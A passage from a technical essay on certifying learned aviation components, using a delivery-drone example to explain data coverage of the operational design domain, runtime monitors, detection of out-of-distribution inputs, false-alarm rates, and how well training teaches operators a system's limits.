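EASA also suggests using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and plotting every point along two or three of them. The points should fill the plot evenly, and a tight cluster or an empty patch may mean that data are missing. But a projection can hide a hole, just as a hollow ball casts the same shadow as a solid one. Other methods compare two data sets, for example to check whether the test data resemble the training data. If both came from the simulator with the midday storms, they would match closely but have the same gap.

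Coverage is harder still to measure for images, because nobody can list all the backgrounds a camera might see. For images, EASA describes a general method that uses a function to estimate the probability that a data set belongs to the expected distribution. The function must return high values for data from that distribution and low values for other data. Developers can test it on both kinds of data without labelling them.

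MLEAP, the European project on approving machine learning, examined how well such methods work in aviation. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. Its three test cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. No method could isolate even some of the factors. The methods gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret, and the attempt on speech data produced nothing helpful. The consortium still found most of the methods useful for organising an assessment. It recommends starting from the ODD to decide which data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find out what is missing.

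### Removing cells that cannot matter

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises an earlier study, from 2023, with the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance staff. The study proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each held enough examples. However, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study demonstrated this only on a small grid of mission patterns and operating environments, and judged the result by eye.

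Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) replace the visual check with a count and try to keep the count manageable. Developers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, where this hides no safety-relevant difference. They next look for dependencies between the remaining parameters and remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter. They then divide what is left into bins, with narrower bins where a parameter affects safety more. A program counts the combinations of bins that contain data and lists the empty ones, which become new scenarios.

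The team tried this on VerticalCAS, a simplified proof-of-concept version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, in which a neural network advises pilots to climb or descend. The team counted simulated test scenarios, but the same arithmetic applies to training data. VerticalCAS has five variables: the altitude difference between the aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice. The chosen bins for these variables give 55,296,000 cells. The team reduced the previous advice to one bin because that variable keeps successive advice consistent and does not describe the aircraft's positions. They also used one bin for the other aircraft's vertical rate, since that aircraft always flew level in the simulations. These two changes left 192,000 cells.

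Physics removed more. The team's aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, about 53.3 feet per second, and a vertical gap under 100 feet counts as a near collision. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that can still end in one is

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

where 1,500 feet is the edge of the ODD. With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet away no longer needs a test. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells.

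The simulations produced 1.97 million rows of data but occupied only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. The method discarded more than two-thirds of these occupied cells, so after the last reduction, the data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Nobody designed the simulations for coverage, so the low figures are unsurprising. The list of 74,415 empty cells is more useful, because the team can use it to choose which scenarios to run next.

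Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude rule, which follows from how fast the aircraft can move, but less so for the other exclusions. Most of the reduction came from fixing two variables, so even full coverage of the remaining cells would leave out intruders that climb or descend. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart assumes that the network will not issue a climb advisory to a pilot who is safely descending, but a test should be able to catch that mistake.

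The drone's operating conditions would also be harder to simplify. Strong wind is less common at dusk than at some other hours, but no physical law rules it out. The method lets developers drop very unlikely combinations of statistically related conditions like these, provided the aviation authority accepts it. An operator would need to know which combinations the developers had dropped, because unlikely weather will still occur eventually.

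### Checking the proportions

To measure representativeness, developers need a target, meaning the proportions they expect in service. Stefani and colleagues, in their paper on representativeness, take these from real operations if they can, then from reference simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. Let P(x) be the expected share of bin x and Q(x) its share in the data. They compare the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and with Cramér's V:

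D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

V = √( Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x) )

Both are zero when the proportions match. The paper rates D below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good and 0.5 or more as a fail. The corresponding values for V are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. These are working guidelines, because EASA sets no thresholds. The wind data, which are split evenly when the expected ratio is nine to one, would get a D of 0.37, which counts as poor, and a V of 1.33, which is a fail.

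The ForMuLA study had instead used significance tests, mainly the chi-squared test, to compare the duration of each flight phase with the expected distribution. These tests give a pass or a fail, and the study reported that data could fail even when they visibly matched the target. The chi-squared statistic equals the number of data points times the sum inside the square root above, so with enough data even a tiny mismatch becomes statistically significant. In the DLR data, the time to closest approach was almost perfectly uniform, as expected, but still failed the test at every bin width the team tried.

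Altitude difference had the opposite problem. The VerticalCAS data spanned 93% of the permitted range and occupied 89.65% of its bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread towards 2,800 feet in either direction. D was 1.04, which is a fail. The mismatch may be partly due to the target, which came from expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences.

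The paper rates the same altitude data "good" on Cramér's V, at 0.17, but this rating looks doubtful. The paper's printed formula divides chi-squared only by the number of data points, whereas its discussion describes also dividing by the degrees of freedom, which are one fewer than the number of bins. The reported values fit only the second version, which makes V about ten times smaller with 100 bins, but the thresholds are meant for the first. By the printed formula, altitude would score about 1.7 and fail on both measures.

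Neither measure reliably detects that a rare condition is missing from the data. Suppose gusts will put 1% of the drone's real landings into the 40 empty cells, and the other 99% match the data perfectly. An empty bin would make D infinite, so the DLR method gives it a share of one in a million. Treating the 40 cells as one bin then gives a D of 0.08 and a V of 0.10, both "good". For this reason Stefani and colleagues require data in every bin before they look at the proportions. But they check one parameter at a time, and the drone has data in every wind bin and every light bin. It could therefore pass the whole representativeness test despite the 40 empty cells, which only a count of combinations would find.

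### When the controller produces its own data

In supervised learning, developers can count the data before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the data are generated during training. The designers choose the wind, light and payload for each simulated landing, so they can decide how many landings to run in each of those cells. The drone's height, tilt and speed, and the pad's position in the camera image, depend on what the controller does. The share of time the drone spends in each of these states therefore changes whenever training changes the controller's parameters.

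Early in training, the drone tumbles and drifts, so it visits many bad states. Later it keeps the pad near the middle of the picture and rarely tilts far. Suppose that, once trained, it never tilts beyond 20 degrees in simulation, even in a 12 m/s wind. That wind speed counts as covered, but a real gust could tip the drone by 35 degrees two metres above a roof. The drone has not practised that state since early in training, and later training may have degraded its response. Developers can reduce this risk by recording the drone's states as well as the weather, and by starting some practice landings from bad positions.

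The DLR data show a related effect, although they come from tests of a trained system, not from reinforcement learning. About 30 seconds before the closest approach, the simulated aircraft automatically followed the system's advice. It therefore settled at a few standard rates of climb and descent, and its vertical rate filled only 64.35% of the bins. Similar runs would mostly add data to bins that were already filled.

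The count also doesn't measure how realistic the simulator is. A full cell labelled "10 to 12 m/s" contains simulated wind, which may differ from the real air behind a chimney. EASA prefers real-world test data, complemented by synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope. If the drone's developers made 200 real test flights, none in wind above 7 m/s, those flights could fill at most a third of the 600 cells and would leave the two highest wind bands empty.

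European rules do not yet settle how to count such data. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA's 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and a later extension is meant to cover reinforcement learning.

### What a count can predict about behaviour

A single data point can make a cell count as covered. In their completeness paper, Stefani and colleagues call this kind of coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, because it shows only that a test took place there, not that the system behaved correctly. The drone might have crashed in every practice landing in a covered cell. Training also maximises a total over all landings, so a cell with 15 of the 40,000 landings accounts for less than 0.04% of them, and the controller can do badly there with almost no effect on its score. Even 71 successful test landings in one cell would not rule out a failure rate of about 4%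 at the usual 95% confidence level.

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, compared coverage with performance for a learned driving function. They trained a planner, which predicts the path a car should take, on recorded drives in Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each moment by nine patterns, such as approaching a junction or following another vehicle, and counted how often each combination c occurred in the Singapore data:

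coverage = min(n, c) / n

Here n is the number of occurrences that the developer considers enough. With n = 30, a combination that occurs 15 times scores 0.5. Braat and colleagues then multiplied coverage by one minus the scene's complexity score, reasoning that complex scenes need more practice. They called the result competence.

Higher competence was associated with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The share of paths that ended more than two metres from the recorded one rose between the lowest and the middle levels of competence, then fell again. In one scene with low competence, the planner correctly stayed still behind the vehicle in front. Braat and colleagues suggest that their nine patterns leave out things that affect the planner. The patterns are coarse, and none of them applied in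 1,618 Boston scenes, such as when the car was in what looked like a car park. A better description might predict errors more accurately. The study concerns planned paths on roads, so its figures do not carry over to a drone, but it is evidence against using coverage to predict success.

For the same reason, an empty cell is weak evidence that the drone will fail. The drone was trained in winds of 8 to 10 m/s in poor light and 10 to 12 m/s in good light, so it may well manage 10 to 12 m/s in poor light. It may also fail, if blur and gusts together make it lose the pad. The developers should tell the pilot that they don't know which will happen.

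Mathematics could in principle replace some of this guesswork with a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. One formula in EASA's guidance limits the gap, with probability 1 − δ, to

√( (d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the family of models is. For a network that recognises pads, with N = 40,000, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.72. A network with no training errors could then still be wrong on 72% of new pictures, as far as the bound can tell. The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. Such bounds also assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so unrepresentative data undermine them.

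### From a coverage table to instructions

A remote pilot can do little with 600 cells, or with the information that the controller practised 40,000 landings. The developers need to merge neighbouring gaps into a few rules, using conditions the pilot can find out before take-off. They have to translate brightness levels into times of day, for instance, and keep practice separate from proof. For the drone, the results might look like this:

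| What the developers find | What they tell the remote pilot |
|---|---|
| No training landings at 10 to 12 m/s in the two darkest light levels | In the last hour of daylight, use automatic landing only if the forecast wind is 8 m/s or less. |
| Few training landings with parcels over 1.6 kg in wind above 8 m/s | The controller has had little practice with heavy parcels in strong wind. Watch the whole descent and be ready to stop it. |
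| No real test flight in wind above 7 m/s | Above 7 m/s, the evidence comes only from simulation. |
| No record of whether the training pads were wet | Nobody knows how well the controller lands on wet pads. Land by hand if you can see standing water. |

To fill in the last row, the developers have to ask separately what they left out of the coverage table, because a count can reveal gaps only in the parameters it includes. The second row depends on a judgement about how many landings are enough, and the pilot should be able to find out what the developers assumed.

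None of these instructions follows from the 93.3% figure. Forty empty cells scattered across the ODD would give the same percentage as forty in one corner, although a controller can probably fill in isolated gaps more easily. Coverage also depends on bin width. If the developers used three wind bins of 4 m/s instead of six of 2 m/s, the landings at 8 to 10 m/s would share a bin with the missing ones at 10 to 12 m/s, and coverage would rise to 100% with the same data.

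The percentage also weights every cell equally, however often a pilot encounters it. A pilot who delivers parcels on summer mornings may never encounter the empty cells, while one who works winter afternoons on a windy coast could encounter them every week.

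## Detecting when the system leaves its operating conditions

The rules a remote pilot gets before take-off are based on a forecast, so an ODD monitor has to check the actual conditions during the flight. If the monitor misses a limit, the display cannot warn the pilot about it.

EASA covers this monitoring in objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 of its concept paper. Under EXP-04, the learned part's output should come with an indication of confidence, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty. Under EXP-05, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". There should also be checks that outputs stay within specified performance boundaries (EXP-06) and that confidence stays at a specified level (EXP-07). Under EXP-08, the applicant must make sure that the recorded data include the results of all these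 checks.

The delivery drone needs both parts of EXP-05 because its training data include heavy parcels and strong winds, but rarely together. A display could therefore use a check that measured parameters are within the ODD, a detector of out-of-distribution inputs, and the model's confidence.

### Checking measured parameters

The simplest monitor compares each sensor reading with a lower and an upper limit. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes how to generate these comparisons from a formal model of the ODD. An engineer enters the parameters and limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. A program then translates each limit into RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. For a small drone with an altitude range of 20 to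 50 metres, the engineer can add warning levels at 25 and 45 metres. The program turns the two limits and two warning levels into four triggers, each pairing a condition with a message. The same specification can check a recorded flight or run on board.

The team tried the method on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737 that a script pushed past its limits. An engineer still had to match each ODD parameter to a log column by hand. The ODD gives height above the ground in metres, but the drone's autopilot records altitude above sea level in millimetres. In the published example, the altitude limits become 200 and 230, which implies ground at 180 metres. At an airfield 30 metres lower, those limits would permit flight up to 80 metres above the ground.

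Some operating conditions have no sensor that measures them directly. Engineers can define a few of these using measurable quantities, such as droplet size and rain rate for "light rain", but "urban environment" is harder to define this way. If a sensor is missing or fails, the monitor cannot determine whether the system is inside its ODD, and Torens and colleagues conclude that nobody can then use the learned component safely. A monitor therefore needs to be able to report "unknown" as well as "inside" and "outside".

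*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2022 flight test that measured how much such limits help. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi approaching its landing site. A neural network looked for people in the images from a downward camera, so that the aircraft could abandon the landing if anyone was there. The network did not steer the drone, but a learned controller that lands by camera needs the same kind of protection. The ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a virtual fence.

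The team flew the route twelve times, with mannequins standing in for people on all but the first flight. Some flights broke the limits on purpose, at altitudes of 10 or 80 metres, at 15 m/s, or with the camera tilted 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random:

| Images | Share of detections that were correct (precision) | Share of mannequins found (recall) |
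|---|---|---|
| All flights | 74% | 51% |
| Inside the ODD only | 96% | 87% |

The limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones. But most of the violations were large, so the result is only weak evidence of whether performance drops at 50 metres or at 70. The network still missed about one mannequin in eight inside the ODD, and a monitor that only checks limits would not flag those misses.

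The test also had practical problems. The monitor needed an unstable version of the flight software, so the team used two flight controllers, one to fly the drone and one to send data to the monitor. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot and sent its results to a ground station as text on the video. The design also includes a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds.

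### Inputs unlike the training data

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with its camera vertical, so every parameter it checked was within limits. A separate monitor calculated each picture's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the grey levels are) and share of pixels on edges. The first three were much the same with and without the tape. The edge share was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so a monitor without that measure would probably have missed the blur. This was a single, severe fault, and the team analysed it after the flight.

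To judge several properties together, the team uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an input x lies from the average μ of the training data, allowing for the way the properties vary together:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each property varies and which ones rise and fall together. Suppose the delivery drone's training parcels average 1 kg with a standard deviation of 0.4 kg, and its motors draw 400 watts on average with a standard deviation of 50. Heavy parcels need more power, so the two have a correlation of 0.9. A 1.8 kg parcel at 500 watts gives a D² of 4.2. A 0.2 kg parcel at 500 watts gives 80, although each value is within its own range. If the training data follow a bell-shaped distribution, only 1% of them score above 9.2, so the monitor should raise an alert for the second parcel. The drone might have a damaged propeller, or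 someone might have entered the wrong weight.

The formula treats the training data as one oval cloud, so inputs that fall in an empty patch inside the cloud still count as familiar. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. For example, the controller may land well on a roof of an unusual colour.

Detection has been harder in some tests on learned controllers. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a controller for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through its runs. They compared eight detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 95% of the time steps after a fault began. At that setting, the Mahalanobis detector also flagged 74% of normal time steps, averaged over the nine faults. The best detector, which predicts the next state from the current state and the controller's command and measures the prediction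 error, flagged 38%.

The averages hide large differences between faults. The best detectors separated sensor noise from normal flight almost perfectly. When the recorded observations lagged behind the flight, the best detector flagged 85% of normal steps, because an old observation looks normal. Another fault changed the lander's motion only when the main engine fired, and the best detector for that fault flagged 76% of normal steps. A detector that guessed at random would flag about 95%. Mittag and colleagues also scaled the lander's motion at every step, which they compare to a shift in payload. The prediction-based detector flagged 70% of normal steps when this change was slight and 17% when it was strong.

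In November the same team published a larger test of fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports that the best detector flagged 12.8% of normal steps while catching 95% of faulty ones. The faults and tasks differed from those in the earlier test, so the drop from 38% does not show that detectors improved. The best detector compares a forward prediction of each step with a backward one. The team recommends a version that uses only the forward prediction, which did about as well and raised alarms sooner.

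They also found that many detectors' scores drift during a normal run, for example as the system nears contact with the ground. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault late in runs that had none. A monitor for the delivery drone would need a separate baseline for each phase of the descent, or it could raise an alarm near the roof on every delivery.

### The model's own confidence

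A network that finds landing pads usually attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each detection. Developers can get another measure of confidence by training several networks from different random starting points and calculating how far their answers spread:

σ² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

Here M is the number of networks, μₘ is network m's output, and μ is the average output. If five networks estimate that the pad's centre is 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 pixels from the left of the picture, the spread σ is 1.4 pixels. If their estimates are 260, 280, 300, 320 and 340, the average is still 300 but the spread is 28 pixels. A landing controller like the one Sun and colleagues trained returns only flight commands, so its developers would have to add such a measure.

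Networks trained on the same pictures can agree on a wrong answer, which makes them look confident. A model's confidence can also stop falling when inputs are very far from its training data. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to estimate its own reliability while predicting gas turbine emissions. On the one turbine with measured emissions, the most confident tenth of predictions had an average error of 0.07, compared with 0.20 overall. On 56 other turbines, average confidence fell from 0.59 to 0.45 as inputs moved away from the training data, then levelled off at 0.46 to 0.48 for the most distant inputs. There were few samples at those distances, but operators relying on the confidence score would have had no extra warning about them.

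Mahalanobis distance alone was also not enough to identify the predictions that Potts and colleagues rated least trustworthy. On the 56 turbines, these predictions were on average slightly closer to the training data than the ones rated most trustworthy. The researchers combine the signals into a trust score from 0 to 100, but they could not check the score on those turbines because they had no emissions measurements from them.

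### When the signals disagree

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied monitors in sequence to a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The out-of-distribution monitor used the same four picture properties as the German flight test. A third monitor compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections, which serves a similar purpose to a confidence score. On 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from training, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The last column below follows from their figures:

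| Monitor | Errors caught, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors. But the network would be wrong on 20% of images rejected at random, so the first two monitors predicted mistakes barely better than chance, partly because the network was often right on images outside its limits. Rejecting those images may still be correct, because the developers vouch for the system only within its limits, but it greatly reduces availability. Dario and colleagues consider current availability too low for safety-critical use.

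The ranking changed when the images were damaged. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected all of them, while the monitor of internal values caught errors in only 4.7% of images, probably because the noise had disturbed those values too. With medium frosted blur, each monitor caught less than a fifth of the errors.

Since each signal can fail on its own, high confidence should not cancel a breached limit. For the delivery drone, the designers might settle disagreements like this:

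| Measured parameters | Input | Confidence | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside limits | Familiar | High | Wind of 11 m/s, which the controller practised in simulation | Stop the descent, because the whole drone's limit is 10 m/s |
| Inside limits | Unfamiliar | High | A glass roof that mirrors the drone's lights | Hover until the pilot has checked the picture |
| Inside limits | Familiar | Low | Leaves over half the pad | Hover and look again, then hand over if confidence stays low |
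| Unknown | Familiar | High | A failed wind sensor | Do not descend unless the pilot has another wind reading |

If the drone records every signal, as EXP-08 requires, the developers can later find out which one was right. EASA also suggests using such records to check whether inputs in service are drifting from the assumptions behind the ODD.

### How often an alert is right

A detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alerts, because ODD exits are rare. Suppose the drones make 10,000 landings and conditions leave the ODD in 1% of them, or 100. A detector that catches 95% of these exits gives 95 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 landings, it gives 495 false alerts, so only about 16% of the pilot's 590 alerts are correct. For half the alerts to be correct with the same 95 exits caught, the detector could wrongly flag only 95 of the 9,900 landings,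 or about 0.96%.

| Change to the example | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.96% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| A windy site where 10% of landings leave the ODD | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| Two such detectors, alert if either one fires | 100 | 965 | 9% |
| Two such detectors, alert only if both fire | 90 | 25 | 78% |

The last two rows assume that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Two detectors that both use the camera would often react to the same low sun, so requiring both to alert would remove fewer false alerts than the table shows. Requiring both also doubles the number of missed exits, from 5 to 10. Two pilots could reasonably form opposite opinions of the same detector if one flew at the windy site and the other flew in the conditions of the first row.

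The false-alarm rate in service may also differ from the one the developers chose. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor, set for 5% false alarms on validation data, had a rate of 26.5% in the test. At that rate, only 3.5% of the drone's alerts would be correct. Another monitor, tested on a different policy, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

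Developers also have to say whether a rate applies to each landing or to each check. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 200 checks in a 20-second descent. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 18% of normal landings will include at least one false alarm. Successive checks resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 0.1%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a way to limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run. The method monitors a learned barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a system will stay out of unsafe states, and the limit holds as long as the certificate is valid.

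### Thresholds, delay and flicker

A monitor raises an alert when its score s passes a threshold δ. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which deals with robot policies, defines the detection time as the first moment this happens:

T = the smallest t for which s(t) > δ

If the score never passes the threshold, T is infinite. Raising δ reduces false alarms but delays correct ones. The same paper averages detection time only over the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures early could look fast. Mittag and colleagues instead count a missed fault as the longest possible delay, which was 334 time steps in the LunarLander test. By that measure, their prediction-based detector took 272 steps on average, although it was the best at telling faulty steps from normal ones. Its threshold was the highest score it gave on a set of normal runs, and the scores for most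 faults took a long time to exceed that.

Averaging recent scores prevents a single odd reading from causing an alert, but it also delays real alerts. Suppose the drone's score jumps from 1 to 5, the threshold is 3, and the monitor averages the last 20 scores at ten per second. The average passes the threshold after 11 new scores, or 1.1 seconds. The pilot of a drone four metres above its pad has about eight seconds in all, so this delay is acceptable, but a five-second delay would leave very little time to act.

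Delays of that size occur. In three of four settings in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), an existing detector for robot policies raised its alarm after the failure had begun. In one of those settings, the average delay was 27% of the run, which would be more than five seconds of a 20-second descent. *RESCUE* examined when intervention could still have saved the task. When the robot carried on after an alarm, every monitor's alarm came too late in more than half of the relevant episodes. The monitors were only part of the cause, because the chance to recover often ended early. In one group of tests, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

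A monitor can give operators more time to respond by warning them before the system reaches a limit. A drone descending at half a metre per second takes ten seconds to go from a 25-metre warning level to a 20-metre limit. When conditions change less steadily, the monitor has to predict whether the system will cross the limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate alerts that warn test pilots of a coming safety violation. This calibration sets the alert threshold from the errors on held-back flights, so its accuracy depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real aircraft.

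When a reading hovers around a threshold, the alert turns on and off repeatedly. With wind readings of 9.8, 10.1, 9.9, 10.2, 9.7 and 10.3 m/s and a single alert threshold of 10 m/s, the pilot would get three alerts in six readings. Engineers prevent this by setting a lower threshold for switching the alert off. If the alert starts above 10 m/s and ends only below 8.5 m/s, the same readings cause one alert. The drawback is that the alert stays on for a while after the wind has dropped back inside the limit.

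The same problem arises when a monitor switches control between a learned function and a backup. The German flight-test paper warns against frequent switching and asks whether the learned function may resume after leaving its ODD. If it may not, one brief gust would force the pilot to land by hand. Otherwise, the designers have to decide how long conditions must stay acceptable before it resumes.

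### Conditions the vehicle cannot sense

Some conditions are beyond the range of any sensor on the vehicle. In slides on automated driving, the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR, 2022) lists accidents and fog beyond the line of sight, planned road works, and freezing surfaces that cause black ice. CEDR wants road infrastructure to supply this information so that a car can anticipate an ODD exit and hand over to the driver in good time. At 130 km/h, a car that detects fog 200 metres ahead reaches it in 5.5 seconds, while a message about fog two kilometres ahead gives 55 seconds.

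The project behind the slides calls this arrangement distributed ODD attribute value awareness. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) describes automated vehicles exchanging information with the infrastructure, including traffic management. Another report from the project, also for CEDR, identifies 40 high-priority conditions, 16 of which concern weather and other surroundings. The project team checked these priorities with vehicle manufacturers and road authorities.

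A message from outside the vehicle can be wrong or out of date, and the vehicle may be unable to check it. Presentation slides published by Traficom (2023), Finland's transport and communications agency, include quality criteria for such data, such as timing. The monitor should therefore store each value with its age and source.

A delivery company could measure the wind with a sensor on each roof it serves. But the monitor should treat the wind as unknown if the latest reading is ten minutes old, because a gust front can arrive in less time than that.

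## Explaining the limits before use

The delivery drone has no sensor for standing water on a pad or shifted contents inside a parcel, so the remote pilot has to know about such conditions before take-off. Companies usually explain limits through manuals, briefings and training. In experiments, these reliably improve people's knowledge of a system but change their behaviour much less often. In most of the experiments, researchers staged failures of driver assistance in cars.

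### What drivers remember from a description

*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis, tested how much drivers should be told about the limits of adaptive cruise control. The system holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but its sensors cannot handle every situation. Three matched groups of 17 drivers each read a different description of the system. All the drivers then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using identical cruise control. They worked on a visual side task as they drove, and the thesis treats a slower pace on that task as a sign that the driver expected trouble.

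| Description | Trust over the three drives | Attention in situations the system might not handle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers eased off the side task as such situations arose |
| Real problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers eased off only after meeting a problem once |
| Extra problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Drivers were less alert to these problems by the second drive |

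A company has little to gain from hiding limits. Drivers who knew about a problem beforehand did not lose trust when it happened, and even a description that overstated the problems lowered trust only at first.

The last row is more worrying for a learned controller, because drivers gradually forgot problems that they had read about but never met. The same happened on real roads when 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times in two months. Their trust and skill levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving, while their memory of limits they had not encountered faded. A remote pilot who takes the drone course in May may not see strong wind near sunset until November. The thesis recommends periodic reminders to counter this forgetting.

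The tone of a briefing matters as well as its contents. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a study in which 90 people drove the same car with the same driver-assistance system. Half heard it was called "AutonoDrive" and got an upbeat introduction to its capabilities. The others heard it was called "DriveAssist" and learned more about its limitations and their own responsibility. The AutonoDrive group was more confident afterward, and some were overconfident.

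The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies, found that drivers often overestimate how well driver assistance systems cope with adverse conditions and complex situations.

### Knowing a limit without acting on it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether instruction helps when a driver suddenly needs it. Their participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing automation. Each supervised a highly reliable but imperfect self-steering car, which followed another vehicle around a test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

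In the third experiment, 60 drivers had attended half an hour of classroom training, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. The trainers told them that the car did not detect objects on the road, and explained a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) still hit the object. In the second experiment, the drivers had only read a two-page manual. Their car drifted into the next lane about halfway through the drive, which might have warned them, but 5 of 16 (31%) still hit the bag. The difference between the two crash rates could easily be due to chance.

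Inattention does not explain these crashes well. Reminders had kept most drivers' eyes on the road, and half of the trained group also had to hold the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could leave their hands off. Eleven of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Across both experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been rationalising their own behaviour.

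The study cannot show how many crashes the training prevented, because it has no comparable untrained group. Drivers in the first experiment received only brief general instructions, but their car braked by itself. The setting may also have encouraged people to wait, because two test leaders rode in the car and nobody expected a rubbish bag to hurt them. Still, the drivers' situation resembles the remote pilot's. For about a quarter of the trained drivers, half an hour of reliable driving by the car outweighed the lesson, and a pilot may have watched hundreds of perfect landings.

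Better teaching methods have not yet closed the gap between knowing a system's limits and acting on them. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) ran two experiments on driver-assistance training, with 60 people in each. They compared plain explanations to interactive feedback, videos to lessons in a real car, and demonstrations to practice. Every kind of training improved knowledge. Feedback helped most in the first experiment, and lessons in a car helped more than videos in the second. But they found no evidence that any type of training led to better decisions about switching the system off when participants drove a simulator into situations where it was unreliable.

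Instruction seems to work better when drivers can see a limit coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise certain failures in advance, then exposed them to those failures and to unpredictable ones. The drivers changed where they looked before predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable ones. All 16 had the training, so the study doesn't show how untrained drivers would have done. For the drone, this result favours limits a pilot can spot on the video, such as "standing water on the pad", over limits such as "average picture brightness below 60".

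### Teaching the limits or teaching the job

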